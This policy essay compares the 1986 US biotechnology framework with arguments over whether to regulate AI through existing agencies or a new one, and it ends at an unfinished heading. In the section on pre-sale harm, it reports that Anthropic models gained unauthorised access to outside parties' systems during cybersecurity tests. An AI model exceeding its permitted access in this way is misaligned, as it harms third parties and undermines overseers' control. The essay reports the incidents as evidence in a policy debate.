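# The 1986 US biotechnology framework as a model for regulating AI through existing agencies

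## What the 1986 framework did and how it assigns products to agencies

The Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology is the US government's policy on which agencies oversee genetically engineered products. The White House published it in the Federal Register on 26 June 1986. It divides the work among three existing agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Each applies laws that Congress had written for broader classes of product, such as drugs, pesticides and plant pests. Congress created no biotechnology agency, and the framework remains in place. Its updates in 1992 and 2017 made only minor changes, according to the policy brief *A call for congressional action* (2025). Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite this history when they argue over whether to leave AI to the agencies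 that already oversee medicine, finance and other fields, or to build a new agency for it.

### From laboratory guidelines to field trials

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have cut from one organism and joined to the DNA of another. A cell that carries it uses the added genes along with its own, so a bacterium can make human insulin and a crop plant can make a substance that kills insects.

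The scientists who used recombinant DNA techniques were the first to worry about them. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, a chapter drawn from a mid-1980s symposium, describes how the scientists' 1973 letter led to a voluntary moratorium on the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and then to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, turned the conference's principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by risk, banned some and set containment levels for others. Experience proved reassuring, so NIH lifted the ban in 1978, and by the mid-1980s the guidelines exempted nearly 90 percent of recombinant DNA experiments.

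The NIH guidelines suited laboratories much better than companies with products to sell. They bound only institutions that took federal money, and NIH could punish a breach only by withdrawing that money. The NIH advisory committee that reviewed proposals met four times a year, had little ecological expertise and covered only recombinant DNA, not related methods such as cell fusion. Bernadine Healy, who led the White House working group on the subject, said the committee was "neither equipped nor desirous" of reviewing commercial products for the whole government.

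By then commercial products were coming. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1980 that inventors could patent engineered organisms, and investment followed. Between 1981 and 1983 NIH approved three releases into open fields. Technical problems stopped the first, of altered maize, and the second, of altered tobacco and tomato plants. The third involved bacteria modified to reduce frost damage on crops. In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, a public interest group, sued NIH for approving such tests without an environmental impact statement. A federal judge halted the bacteria test and barred NIH from approving others. In February 1985 an appeals court decided that a shorter environmental assessment would be enough. Meanwhile EPA announced that it also had authority over the bacteria.

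Because authority was this unclear, a company could submit the same proposal to more than one reviewer. *Regulating Science* (Fogleman 1987) describes how the firm Agracetus, hoping for a quicker answer, sent USDA a proposal that the NIH committee was still reviewing.

### The decision against a new statute or agency

In the spring of 1984, the Reagan administration formed an interagency working group to consider whether the rules for conventionally made products would be adequate for genetically engineered ones. The group published a proposal on 31 December 1984. The final version, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), kept the proposal's central conclusion that existing laws were mostly adequate. Certain microbial products needed extra requirements, but the agencies could impose them under existing statutes.

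The Office gave two reasons for preferring existing laws to a new one. Existing laws "could provide more immediate regulatory protection and certainty for the industry", and the Office saw no single statute that could cover all the products of genetic engineering. These included foods, drugs, pesticides and industrial microbes, whose uses different agencies already regulated. The Office also cited a report by government experts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, who had found no scientific basis for legislation specific to recombinant DNA.

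The White House was also open about its commercial motives. In a statement of 20 June 1986, it called the United States the world leader in biotechnology and promised a structure "neither unduly burdensome nor carelessly incomplete" (Reagan Library, 1986). Marden (2003) writes in *Risk and Regulation* that the White House worked to preserve American dominance and thwarted attempts to legislate.

House committees held hearings in 1983, 1984 and 1985, and some members wanted a law specific to the technology. They worried in part that the Toxic Substances Control Act, which EPA planned to use for many microbes, requires the agency to prove that a substance poses an unreasonable risk, whereas the drug and pesticide laws require the manufacturer to show that its product is safe. Don Fuqua, chairman of the House Science and Technology Committee, proposed a more modest bill, H.R. 4452. The Pink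 Sheet's *Biotechnology Good Manufacturing and Laboratory Practice Guidelines* reported that the bill would have written an interagency science committee into law and had it draft guidelines for laboratory and manufacturing practice. The administration had already set up a committee of that name by executive action, and it was never established by statute. Outside Congress, Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly wanted to keep the NIH committee or its equivalent as a single oversight group, and Fogleman argued in 1987 that Congress should charge one agency with regulating biotechnology research.

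None of this gathered enough support. Even Senator Albert Gore, who had earlier proposed more structured public oversight, told the National Academies symposium that he saw no need for new legislation at that time. But the claim that existing law was enough was open to dispute. Fogleman pointed out that Congress had not designed any of the statutes for biotechnology, and that in 1977 a committee of eighteen federal agencies had found them inadequate for recombinant DNA research.

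### Which agency reviews what

The basic rule is that a product's use decides who regulates it, as it does for conventional products. A developer therefore starts from what the product is for, and only in some cases has to ask what kind of organism it is. The main assignments in 1986 were these:

| Agency | Statute | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Use as a drug, medical device or food additive; a harmful added substance in food | Win approval before selling a new drug or additive; keep food free of harmful additions |
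| FDA | Public Health Service Act | Use as a vaccine, serum, blood product or similar treatment for people | Obtain licences for the product and the factory |
| EPA | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act | Use of a microorganism as a pesticide | Notify EPA before certain small field tests; register the product before sale |
| EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act | A "new" microorganism for commercial uses that the act does not exclude | File a notice 90 days before manufacture |
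| USDA | Federal Plant Pest Act and Plant Quarantine Act | An organism that is, or may be, a plant pest | Obtain a permit before import, interstate movement or release |
| USDA | Virus-Serum-Toxin Act | Use as a vaccine or similar product for animals | Obtain licences for the product and the factory |

FDA changed least, announcing no new procedures and saying that it would judge each product case by case according to its intended use. It still considered how a product was made. The first human growth hormone from engineered bacteria, for example, had one more amino acid than the natural hormone, and FDA noted that such a difference could affect how the drug works and how much testing it needs. For food, the agency relied on two provisions. One lets it act against food containing an added substance that may injure health. The other requires advance approval of any food additive, unless qualified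 experts generally recognise the substance as safe.

EPA already registered microbes that farmers and foresters used as pesticides, and it normally required no permit for pesticide tests on ten acres or less. But a living microbe can multiply and spread beyond the test plot, so EPA required notice before even a small test of an engineered microbial pesticide. It gave itself 30 days to review the types it was less concerned about and 90 days to review the others.

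Microbes with other uses, such as breaking down pollutants or extracting metals, fell under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress had written for chemicals. EPA reasoned that a microorganism and its DNA are "chemical substances", a reading that Fogleman thought might not hold. Since the act requires advance notice only of new substances, EPA also had to define when a microbe is new. It decided that a microbe is new if someone has deliberately combined in it genetic material from different genera (a genus is the rank above species in biological classification). It exempted well-characterised DNA that regulates other genes and codes for nothing itself. EPA admitted that science offers no absolute standard for newness. It chose the genus partly because genes pass between genera less often in nature, and partly because companies and inspectors can both look up a genus. Once a company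 has given notice, it may start production if EPA takes no action within the review period.

USDA regulates engineered organisms that may be plant pests, meaning organisms that can injure plants or cause disease in them. A rule it proposed the same day defined a "regulated article" as an engineered organism whose donor, recipient or vector (the agent that carries the new gene in) belongs to a listed group containing plant pests. The department could add any other engineered organism it had reason to believe was a pest. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service does this work and also licenses animal vaccines. A separate USDA service inspects meat and poultry.

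### When two agencies have a claim

The Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted one agency for each product use "to the extent possible". Where two or more agencies had jurisdiction, it named a lead agency in a chart. FDA leads on food, with USDA's inspectors responsible for meat and poultry. USDA leads on plants and animals, and FDA is also involved when people will eat them. EPA leads on microbial pesticides, and USDA is also involved when the microbe may be a plant pest or an animal pathogen.

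When a developer combines genes within a single genus and one source organism causes disease, the microbe's intended use determines which agency is responsible. USDA alone handles agricultural uses other than pest control. EPA leads on non-agricultural uses, and USDA is also involved if the microbe needs a USDA permit. A separate chart covered research and often made the funding agency the lead.

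Even when one agency leads, the developer must comply with the other agency's law. A pesticide microbe that combines genera and contains genes from a plant pathogen needs both an EPA review and a USDA permit. The two agencies promised to appoint contacts and to avoid asking for the same data twice. Eighteen commenters had told USDA that both it and EPA proposed to regulate agricultural microorganisms, and USDA agreed that their jurisdictions could overlap.

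### Three principles and how far the text follows them

Marden identifies three principles in the policy as the Reagan and first Bush administrations developed it. Regulators should look at the product, not the process that made it. They should act only on risks that science can verify. And they should treat engineered products as continuous with existing ones, so existing statutes are enough to regulate them.

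The clearest sign of the first principle is a change EPA made between the proposal and the final text. In 1984 it had proposed to treat a microbe as new if its makers had used certain techniques, including recombinant DNA. Many commenters objected that using a technique does not guarantee a new combination of traits. They argued that technique is also a poor guide to risk, since engineered organisms may be harmless and unengineered ones dangerous, and that singling out the new techniques would favour older methods even where the newer ones were as safe or safer. EPA gave way and focused instead on release into the environment, pathogens and new combinations of traits.

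The move away from process-based regulation was incomplete. "Product-based" describes FDA's approach well, but USDA's and EPA's triggers still depend partly on how an organism was made. USDA's definition of a regulated article covers only organisms "altered or produced through genetic engineering", so a conventionally bred plant with the same trait never meets it. EPA's test is whether someone deliberately combined genera, which is partly a question of how the microbe was made.

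The principle of verifiable risk fits the 1986 text even more loosely. EPA chose its categories partly because the effects of the organisms in them were uncertain. It told companies planning field releases of new microbes to assume that the microbes might present a risk unless they had data to the contrary. This approach is more precautionary than the principle suggests. Marden criticizes the policy as a whole, arguing that the White House never defined which scientific risks would count and discouraged agencies from looking for them.

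The Office presented the new methods as an extension of the older ones that had produced hybrid maize, cheese and vaccines. USDA stated that engineered farm and forestry products would not differ fundamentally from conventional ones. Fourteen commenters agreed with this and six disagreed, some of them because moving genes across species barriers might have its own ecological effects.

### A policy statement without new legal power

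The brief *A call for congressional action* describes the framework as a policy interpretation of how existing laws apply to biotechnology. The framework is not a statute and gave agencies no new powers. EPA's section of it therefore took effect immediately only where the agency's statutes and regulations already covered a product. Elsewhere, EPA had to propose rules through the ordinary process and ask companies to comply voluntarily in the meantime. This was the case for small field tests under the Toxic Substances Control Act, because existing regulations exempted research.

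All of USDA's new authority came from Congress. The Food Security Act of 1985 extended the veterinary law to products sold within a single state and made the Secretary of Agriculture responsible for "appropriate controls" on agricultural biotechnology.

The framework's legal status also protected it. The Foundation on Economic Trends went back to court and asked District Judge Gesell to declare the framework illegal and stop its operation. The court dismissed the case in December 1986. According to Fogleman, it held that the foundation had no standing because the framework was not a rulemaking. She still had doubts about the document's authority, writing that clarifying what federal laws mean is a task for Congress and the courts.

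### One crop, three agencies

Maize that makes its own insecticide illustrates this division. Growers have long used the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, as a pesticide. Plant scientists can put the gene for its insect-killing protein into maize, so that the plant produces the protein in its tissue.

USDA is the first agency involved, because the developer must grow the maize outdoors before anyone can sell it. Maize is not a plant pest, but it becomes a regulated article if the developer inserts the gene using *Agrobacterium*, a plant pest that causes tumours. The developer then needs a permit for the field trial, and USDA assesses whether the plant could spread a pest or disease to other crops. If the donor, vector and recipient all come from outside the listed groups, the maize is not a regulated article unless USDA has some other reason to suspect that it is a plant pest.

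EPA is concerned with the insecticide, but its 1986 statement covers microbes and leaves out whole plants. It therefore applied to a company that sprayed live engineered Bt on a field, but not to one that put the gene into maize. The pesticide law is broader than the statement, and EPA later applied it to such plants. According to Marden, the agency registers the pesticide in an engineered plant before sale and sets a tolerance, the largest residue that food may contain. EPA thus reviews the protein and its effects on the environment, while USDA remains responsible for the plant as a crop.

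FDA looks at the maize as food. It warned in 1986 that putting a gene for a pesticide into a plant "may constitute adulteration" of food from that plant, and said it would judge such cases one by one, working with USDA where appropriate. It asks whether the change has added something harmful or raised the level of a substance already there, and whether anything new in the food counts as an additive that needs approval. In practice, developers consult the agency. FDA completed consultations on 81 insect-resistant crops between 1995 and 2024, according to *A call for congressional action*.

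The agencies divide the work differently for a different trait. Maize that tolerates a weedkiller does not produce its own pesticide, so EPA reviews the new use of the weedkiller instead. USDA and FDA ask much the same questions as before.

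## The case for regulating AI through existing agencies

Three agencies review Bt maize because it is a crop, a pesticide and a food. People who favor regulating AI through existing agencies reason similarly. They argue that the risks of an AI system depend mostly on how it is used, and that for most uses some agency already knows the field and has a law to apply. Under this approach, called sectoral regulation, the agencies already responsible for each field oversee the use of a technology in that field.

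### Expertise and the economy-wide regulator

In May 2023, senators discussed licensing powerful AI systems and creating a federal agency to do it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied with *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. The institute argues that governments create specialised agencies to divide labour by expertise, so anyone proposing a new agency has to name the expertise that is missing. It grants that there may be some advantage in collecting knowledge of how models work in one place, since that knowledge is much the same in every field. But knowing whether and how to regulate AI depends on the particular use. The risks of AI in policing have little in common with its risks in music, and the expertise to judge them "already resides in dozens of existing agencies".

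An agency with power over every use of AI would have to rebuild all of that. It would be what the institute calls an economy-wide regulator, and would take over work that belongs to Congress and to parts of dozens of other agencies. The United States has never had a regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics. It has relied on the courts, consumer protection law, competition and rules for particular applications.

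This is a strong argument against an agency for all AI, but a much weaker one against an agency that would oversee only the few companies training the largest models, because such an agency could leave medicine, hiring and lending to their current regulators. The R Street Institute also warns of regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the companies it regulates, and that objection might apply to the narrower agency. The institute thinks the risk is highest for regulators of a single industry, and that today's leading AI companies would help write rules that burden their rivals. But several existing agencies also regulate particular industries, so the capture argument counts against them too.

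The White House relied on the arguments from use and expertise in 1986. It wrote in its policy statement that existing statutes supplied "a basic network of agency jurisdiction over both research and products" (quoted in the National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology*, 2017). Kamau (2016) writes in *The Federal Government Updates Biotech Regulations* that the aim was to match each innovation with the agency that had the most experience in its field, though choosing between agencies with overlapping interests proved difficult in practice. The 1986 text contains only a weaker argument related to the economy-wide one. The White House doubted that one statute could cover every product, which concerns the breadth of a law rather than the power of an agency. It did not give regulatory capture as a reason.

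The R Street Institute's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, also from 2023, argues that rules should address what AI systems do rather than the data, code and design that go into them. This approach is similar to product-based regulation in biotechnology.

### Applying existing law at once

The last argument is that existing agencies can act sooner, because they can use the laws they have while Congress is still debating a new one. The White House made the same argument for biotechnology in 1986. Some agencies have already used existing laws to regulate AI. The R Street Institute notes that FDA had been reviewing medical devices with AI in them for years, and that in February 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used its recall power to have Tesla update the self-driving software in more than 300,000 cars.

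Some of today's advocates want to rely on existing law so that the government can learn more about AI before writing detailed rules. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) call this approach strategic forbearance in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. They argue that nobody yet knows what AI will be used for, so a detailed rule written now is likely to forbid useful things and miss real harms. In their view, laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products can deal with the harms that do occur while the government learns what a better rule would need to include. Their precedent is commercial spaceflight, where a 2004 law held back most safety rules for passenger flights but left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of licensing launches and investigating accidents. Regulators stepped in earlier under the 1986 framework, since EPA required notice before even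 small tests of engineered microbial pesticides.

Fruits and colleagues also supply some of the best evidence that old laws can fit AI badly. Federal rules require light vehicles to have brakes that a foot can operate, which makes little sense for a car without a driver. Manufacturers can ask for an exemption, as General Motors did in January 2018 for a self-driving car based on the Chevrolet Bolt. The highway safety agency took 15 months to ask for public comment on the petition, and it had made no final decision when the company withdrew it in 2020. Fruits and colleagues want agencies to find and rewrite such rules, and to make more use of waivers and pilot programmes until they do. That is reasonable, but it means agencies can act "at once" only where the old law already fits. EPA had the same trouble in 1986 with small field tests of industrial microbes.

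### Who draws on biotechnology

Few people who make this case for AI seem to cite the Coordinated Framework by name, although it is the closest American example of what they want. They tend to cite other precedents. The R Street Institute observes that the country never had a "Federal Computer Commission", and Fruits and colleagues use the example of spaceflight.

In The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* (2023), Christopher Caine and David Beier do draw on the history of biotechnology, using it to warn against "excessive centralization of AI rules" and to favor rules specific to each subject. Caine heads a business-oriented nonprofit, and Beier is a venture capitalist and former executive at the biotechnology companies Amgen and Genentech. They begin with a dire prediction that Jeremy Rifkin made after scientists cloned Dolly. Rifkin led the Foundation on Economic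 Trends, which had sued to stop the first field trials. They write that officials understood little of the science and that many in Congress overestimated its risks. They credit Senator Ted Kennedy with preventing regulatory excess, and they think this is a large part of why Massachusetts now leads in discovering medicines. When genome editing arrived in 2012, scientists paused some lines of research and let self-regulation and new rules develop.

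The examples in the article in The Hill support its warning about overregulation better than its warning about centralisation. A pause on research and a senator's restraint provide little evidence about whether one agency or several should regulate. The article does not mention the 1986 decision to use several agencies, which would have been a much more relevant example.

### One model under three regulators

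Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model, one with no single intended use, and three companies build products on it. The first product ranks job applicants, the second marks possible tumours on scans for a radiologist, and the third decides whether a lender should approve a loan. Someone following the 1986 method would ask what each product is for and pay little attention to the model they share.

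The hiring tool comes under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whether a manager or a program sorts the applications. The commission does not approve hiring software before employers use it. It investigates complaints and can sue, so it mostly acts after an employer has turned people away.

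FDA regulates the scan reader as a medical device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act because the company intends it for diagnosis. Makers of high-risk devices must get FDA's approval before selling them. Fruits and colleagues point out that FDA built this process for fixed designs such as pacemakers, and that a significant change requires a new submission. If the developer updated the shared model, the medical product might need a new FDA submission, while the hiring and lending products could receive the update the same day.

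The lending tool comes under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other financial regulators enforce. The act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other traits, and it requires them to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. The R Street Institute opposes a general duty to make AI explainable, partly because even the people who train deep networks often cannot explain a given decision. That position is awkward in lending, where existing law already requires something similar.

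More than one agency can still have jurisdiction over a product, as with the maize. The Federal Trade Commission could also act against any of the three companies that made deceptive claims about its product.

The method gives an answer for each use, but the protection is uneven because FDA can keep a high-risk product off the market while the other agencies mostly respond to harm. This difference comes from the statutes, as it did between drugs and industrial chemicals in 1986. No agency in the example examines the model itself, so the method misses any danger that arises before someone chooses a use for the model.

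### The White House recommendation and its fate in Congress

Sectoral regulation is now the executive branch's stated position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to lawmakers published on 20 March, states that "Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends that lawmakers instead support AI applications in each sector through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards.

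The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* welcomed the White House's 2026 AI framework as a sensible basis for governing AI. But the framework gives far less detail than its 1986 counterpart on how to divide work among agencies. Its recommendation is a single bullet point that names no agency. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the framework is a non-binding list of requests to Congress and gives the executive branch no instructions. For health care, Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, expect continued reliance on the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. The law firm Cooley, in *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026), warns that agencies may produce fragmented rules if nobody has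 authority to coordinate them.

The White House also wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. CSET infers that the administration would prefer Congress to forbid such state rules without replacing them with federal ones. If so, regulation of the most powerful models would mainly cover how they are used.

Congress has not enacted the recommendation, and several prominent bills depart from it. Two days before the White House published it, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a 291-page draft that would create new institutions and a formal programme for evaluating advanced AI, according to Crossan and colleagues. On the day of publication, five House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the executive order behind the White House's effort and protect state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years and write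 existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, went further. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with power to write rules for the developers of the largest models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The new officer would work within an existing department, as supporters could point out, but would make rules specifically for AI, which is hard to square with the White House's request. The bill would also use a training threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations to determine which models it covers. In the terms of the biotechnology debate, this is process-based regulation, because the trigger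 is how a model was made.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is one of the bill's sponsors. In 2023 the R Street Institute based its case for regulating outcomes on an essay in which he warned against rules that focus on "mechanisms instead of on outcomes". House leaders sent the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it was still there in September.

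By then members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November the Democrats won both chambers. Senator John Hickenlooper then wrote to the two candidates for majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. He suggested a select committee and asked for clear rules to hold AI companies accountable (Hickenlooper, 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and a joint committee of Congress (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).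 Either committee would oversee AI policy but would not be a regulator.

### Agencies without AI specialists

An agency can know its field well but have nobody who can test an AI model. A civil rights lawyer may recognise a discriminatory hiring practice, but finding one in a program that ranks thousands of applicants takes other skills. Advocates of the sectoral approach partly accept this. Adam Thierer, an R Street fellow who testified to a House subcommittee in 2024, wrote that agencies mostly have the right legal tools but "might need additional resources or training". He wanted Congress to begin with an inventory of what agencies can already do.

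The better reply is to separate technical expertise from policy expertise. If knowledge of how models work is common to every field, one body can hold it and lend it to all the regulators, who keep their own powers and judgement about acceptable risk. The Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a June draft from the House Science Committee Republicans (2026) would have established a Center for AI Security and Innovation there by statute. Fruits and colleagues propose that the White House budget office coordinate guidance on how existing laws apply to AI, so that agencies do not contradict one another. The executive order described in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) also calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate work on AI cybersecurity. The interagency science committee played a similar role in the 1986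 framework.

This reply depends on money and staff that Congress has to provide. The White House asked for enough technical capacity to understand the most advanced models, but only in national security agencies. It made no such request for the agencies that regulate medicine, hiring or credit, though its approach depends on them.

A shared technical body may also be hard to limit to technical work. Under the June House draft, developers would report accidents to the Commerce centre, and the centre would license the outside organisations that audit those developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The centre would then begin to regulate AI developers itself while still lending its expertise to other agencies.

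## The case for an AI agency or a stronger central coordinator

A body that lends expertise to other agencies and licenses auditors is already partly an AI regulator. Some people want to go further and create a dedicated AI agency that can make and enforce its own rules. Others want a central coordinator that would leave the rules to existing regulators and try to make their work fit together. Evidence for one proposal often supports the other only weakly.

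The best-known call for an agency came from industry. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the country needed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. Two days later Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a Digital Platform Commission whose remit would include AI. That summer, Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* argued more generally that AI moves too fast for agencies that add it to older duties. But it also accepted that existing statutes cover fraud and discrimination committed with AI, and that the agencies responsible for those statutes mostly just need to act. The case for a new agency therefore depends on the problems that would remain after they did.

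### A product with no intended use

The general-purpose model is the main case that remains. The 1986 method sorts products by intended use, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot name an intended use because of how such models are made.

Engineers train a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications, on examples paired with correct answers. A general-purpose language model learns instead by filling in missing words in a huge body of text. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that this training gives the model an internal representation that other people can adapt for hiring, coding or writing children's stories. They can do so without knowing how the developer built the model, and without the developer knowing what they want it for.

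The lack of a set task also makes testing harder. An examiner can check a loan scorer against past cases with known outcomes, and a second examiner can repeat the check. Nobody can do quite the same for a model without a set task, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between those abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

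They nevertheless reach the opposite conclusion from advocates of an agency. They argue that generality makes the model "a poor regulatory target", because its uses have so little in common that a rule for the model can only address technical properties, such as size or the computing power used in training. These are poor proxies for harm, so they want regulators to target uses and effects instead. This is convincing for harms that come from use, since a rule broad enough to cover both bedtime stories and tenant screening will contain little that is specific to either. It is less convincing for harms that occur before anyone has chosen a use.

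### Harm before any sale

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside parties' systems during cybersecurity tests that it regularly runs before release. It analysed the incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One was an internal research model, and all of them ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

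The 1986 method cannot classify this case because there was no product, customer or use apart from the test. Federal anti-hacking law is a poor substitute. It punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and it applies after the event.

Much of what the public knows about the incidents depends on how carefully Anthropic investigated itself. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch, and Anthropic came across the fourth incident after it began gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator now investigating by agreement with the company. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

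EPA and USDA also oversaw certain biotechnology field tests before products were sold. They could do this because an organism's intended use or source organisms determined which agency was responsible for the test. The analogy with 1986 is weakest here, because a general-purpose model has no comparable feature to identify the responsible agency.

The incidents can also be read more modestly, as a case for a containment standard like those NIH once set for recombinant DNA laboratories. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Congress could adopt such a standard without creating an agency, though someone would need the authority to enforce it.

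### All AI, or only the most capable models?

The argument for a regulator concerns a few companies and their most capable models, not all AI. A tumour detector trained for one job has an intended use, so FDA can review it. A small general-purpose model that cannot break into computer systems poses little danger during testing.

Bills in Congress target roughly that group. Representative Jay Obernolte said that his FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Both bills would give new powers to an existing department,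 so someone could accept the whole argument from testing and still see no need for a separate agency.

Deciding which models to cover is difficult. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected when the Biden administration used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure that now appears in the FRONTIER Act. It pointed out that the threshold excluded every system then in operation, and that risk depends closely on where people deploy a system. Larger models have since weakened the first objection, but the second still applies and is similar to Wang and colleagues' complaint about proxies.

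### Australia's gene technology regulator

Biotechnology also provides a precedent for a dedicated regulator. Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, in force since June 2001, created the Gene Technology Regulator, an independent statutory office. Separate authorities still assess foods, medicines and pesticides, so cotton that makes its own Bt insecticide needs both the gene technology regulator's licence and the pesticide authority's approval. Australia in effect added a regulator for the technique itself to a set of product regulators much like the American one.

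The act is a clear case of process-based regulation. As Yusoff (2025), in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, sets out, it covers any technique for modifying genes and prohibits all "dealings" with a modified organism, including making, breeding, supplying or possessing it, unless they fall into a permitted class:

| Class | Typical work | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Basic laboratory methods | Containment; little individual review |
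| Notifiable low-risk | Listed laboratory work of low risk | A certified facility; assessment by the institution's biosafety committee |
| Licensed | Higher-risk contained work; release into the environment | A case-by-case risk assessment and a licence with conditions |
| Emergency | Response to a disease outbreak or pest | A temporary decision by the minister, with the Regulator's advice |

When someone applies for one of the main licences, the Regulator prepares a risk assessment and risk management plan, typically 40 to 80 pages long, on how the organism might harm people or the environment and how to control those risks. The Regulator must consult a technical committee of scientists with at least one lay member, may consult an ethics and community committee, and typically invites public comment on the draft. The Regulator issues a licence only if satisfied that the holder can manage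 the risks, and does not consider economic benefits. Once a licence is issued, the institution's biosafety committee oversees the work and reports every year, and the Regulator conducts inspections and spot checks. Ministers set policy for the scheme but are not involved in individual applications.

This system is the most direct biotechnology precedent for regulating the testing of AI models, because it covers laboratory work long before anyone has a product. If an AI law treated testing a powerful model as a dealing, tests like Anthropic's would have needed approved containment, whatever the model was for.

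In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, Powles and Yusoff argue that Australia should regulate AI the way it regulates gene technology. They credit that system's success to a single protective mission, expert committees that keep lobbyists at a distance, and public input into risk assessment. Some object that AI is already too widespread to regulate this way. Powles and Yusoff reply that molecular biology is widespread too, and that the Gene Technology Regulator copes by moving familiar work into the exempt and low-risk classes. After a change in 2011, for example, many gene therapy trials needed only a local committee's review, and experts cited by Yusoff think this helped attract trials to Australia.

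The caseload suggests the plan would be harder to run than that. Since 2001 the Regulator has assessed 944 applications in the two main licence streams and approved just under 15,000 low-risk dealings, with 231 biosafety committees sharing the work. Australia has around 650 AI companies, and Australians also use products from foreign ones. Yusoff would hand routine oversight to internal committees, for instance in hospitals, but concedes that the approach "would likely curb innovation and uptake". This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Yusoff's earlier article with Powles that such regulation saves innovation. A version limited to the developers of the most capable models would be far easier to run, but much narrower than what Powles and Yusoff propose.

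### RAND's comparison with genetic engineering

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Its discussion of genetic engineering focuses on the scientists' own restraint, starting with the moratorium before Asilomar. The report does not discuss the 1986 division of responsibility among agencies.

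Vermeer argues that the moratorium worked because a fairly small community agreed on the risks and kept to narrow technical questions. Later calls to hold off on editing human embryos were less successful. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and leading researchers then disagreed about whether another moratorium would help. Vermeer expects a pause in AI research to fail without agreement about the risks, and notes that even many signatories of a 2023 open letter ignored the pause it proposed.

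Vermeer concludes that the genetic engineering model might suit AI that is easy to develop but very risky. Trusted bodies such as the National Academies would turn researchers' shared norms into guidelines. For AI that takes vast resources and depends on equipment that governments can monitor, he takes nuclear technology and the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model. Today's most capable models fit the second description better, so under his scheme biotechnology is the wrong analogue for the models that matter most to the case for an agency. His account better supports people who want a coordinator.

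It also contains a warning for anyone following Australia's approach. Genetic engineers nearly always work with physical things, such as cell cultures, which inspectors can find and count, whereas a trained model is a file that people can copy.

### A coordinator and its powers

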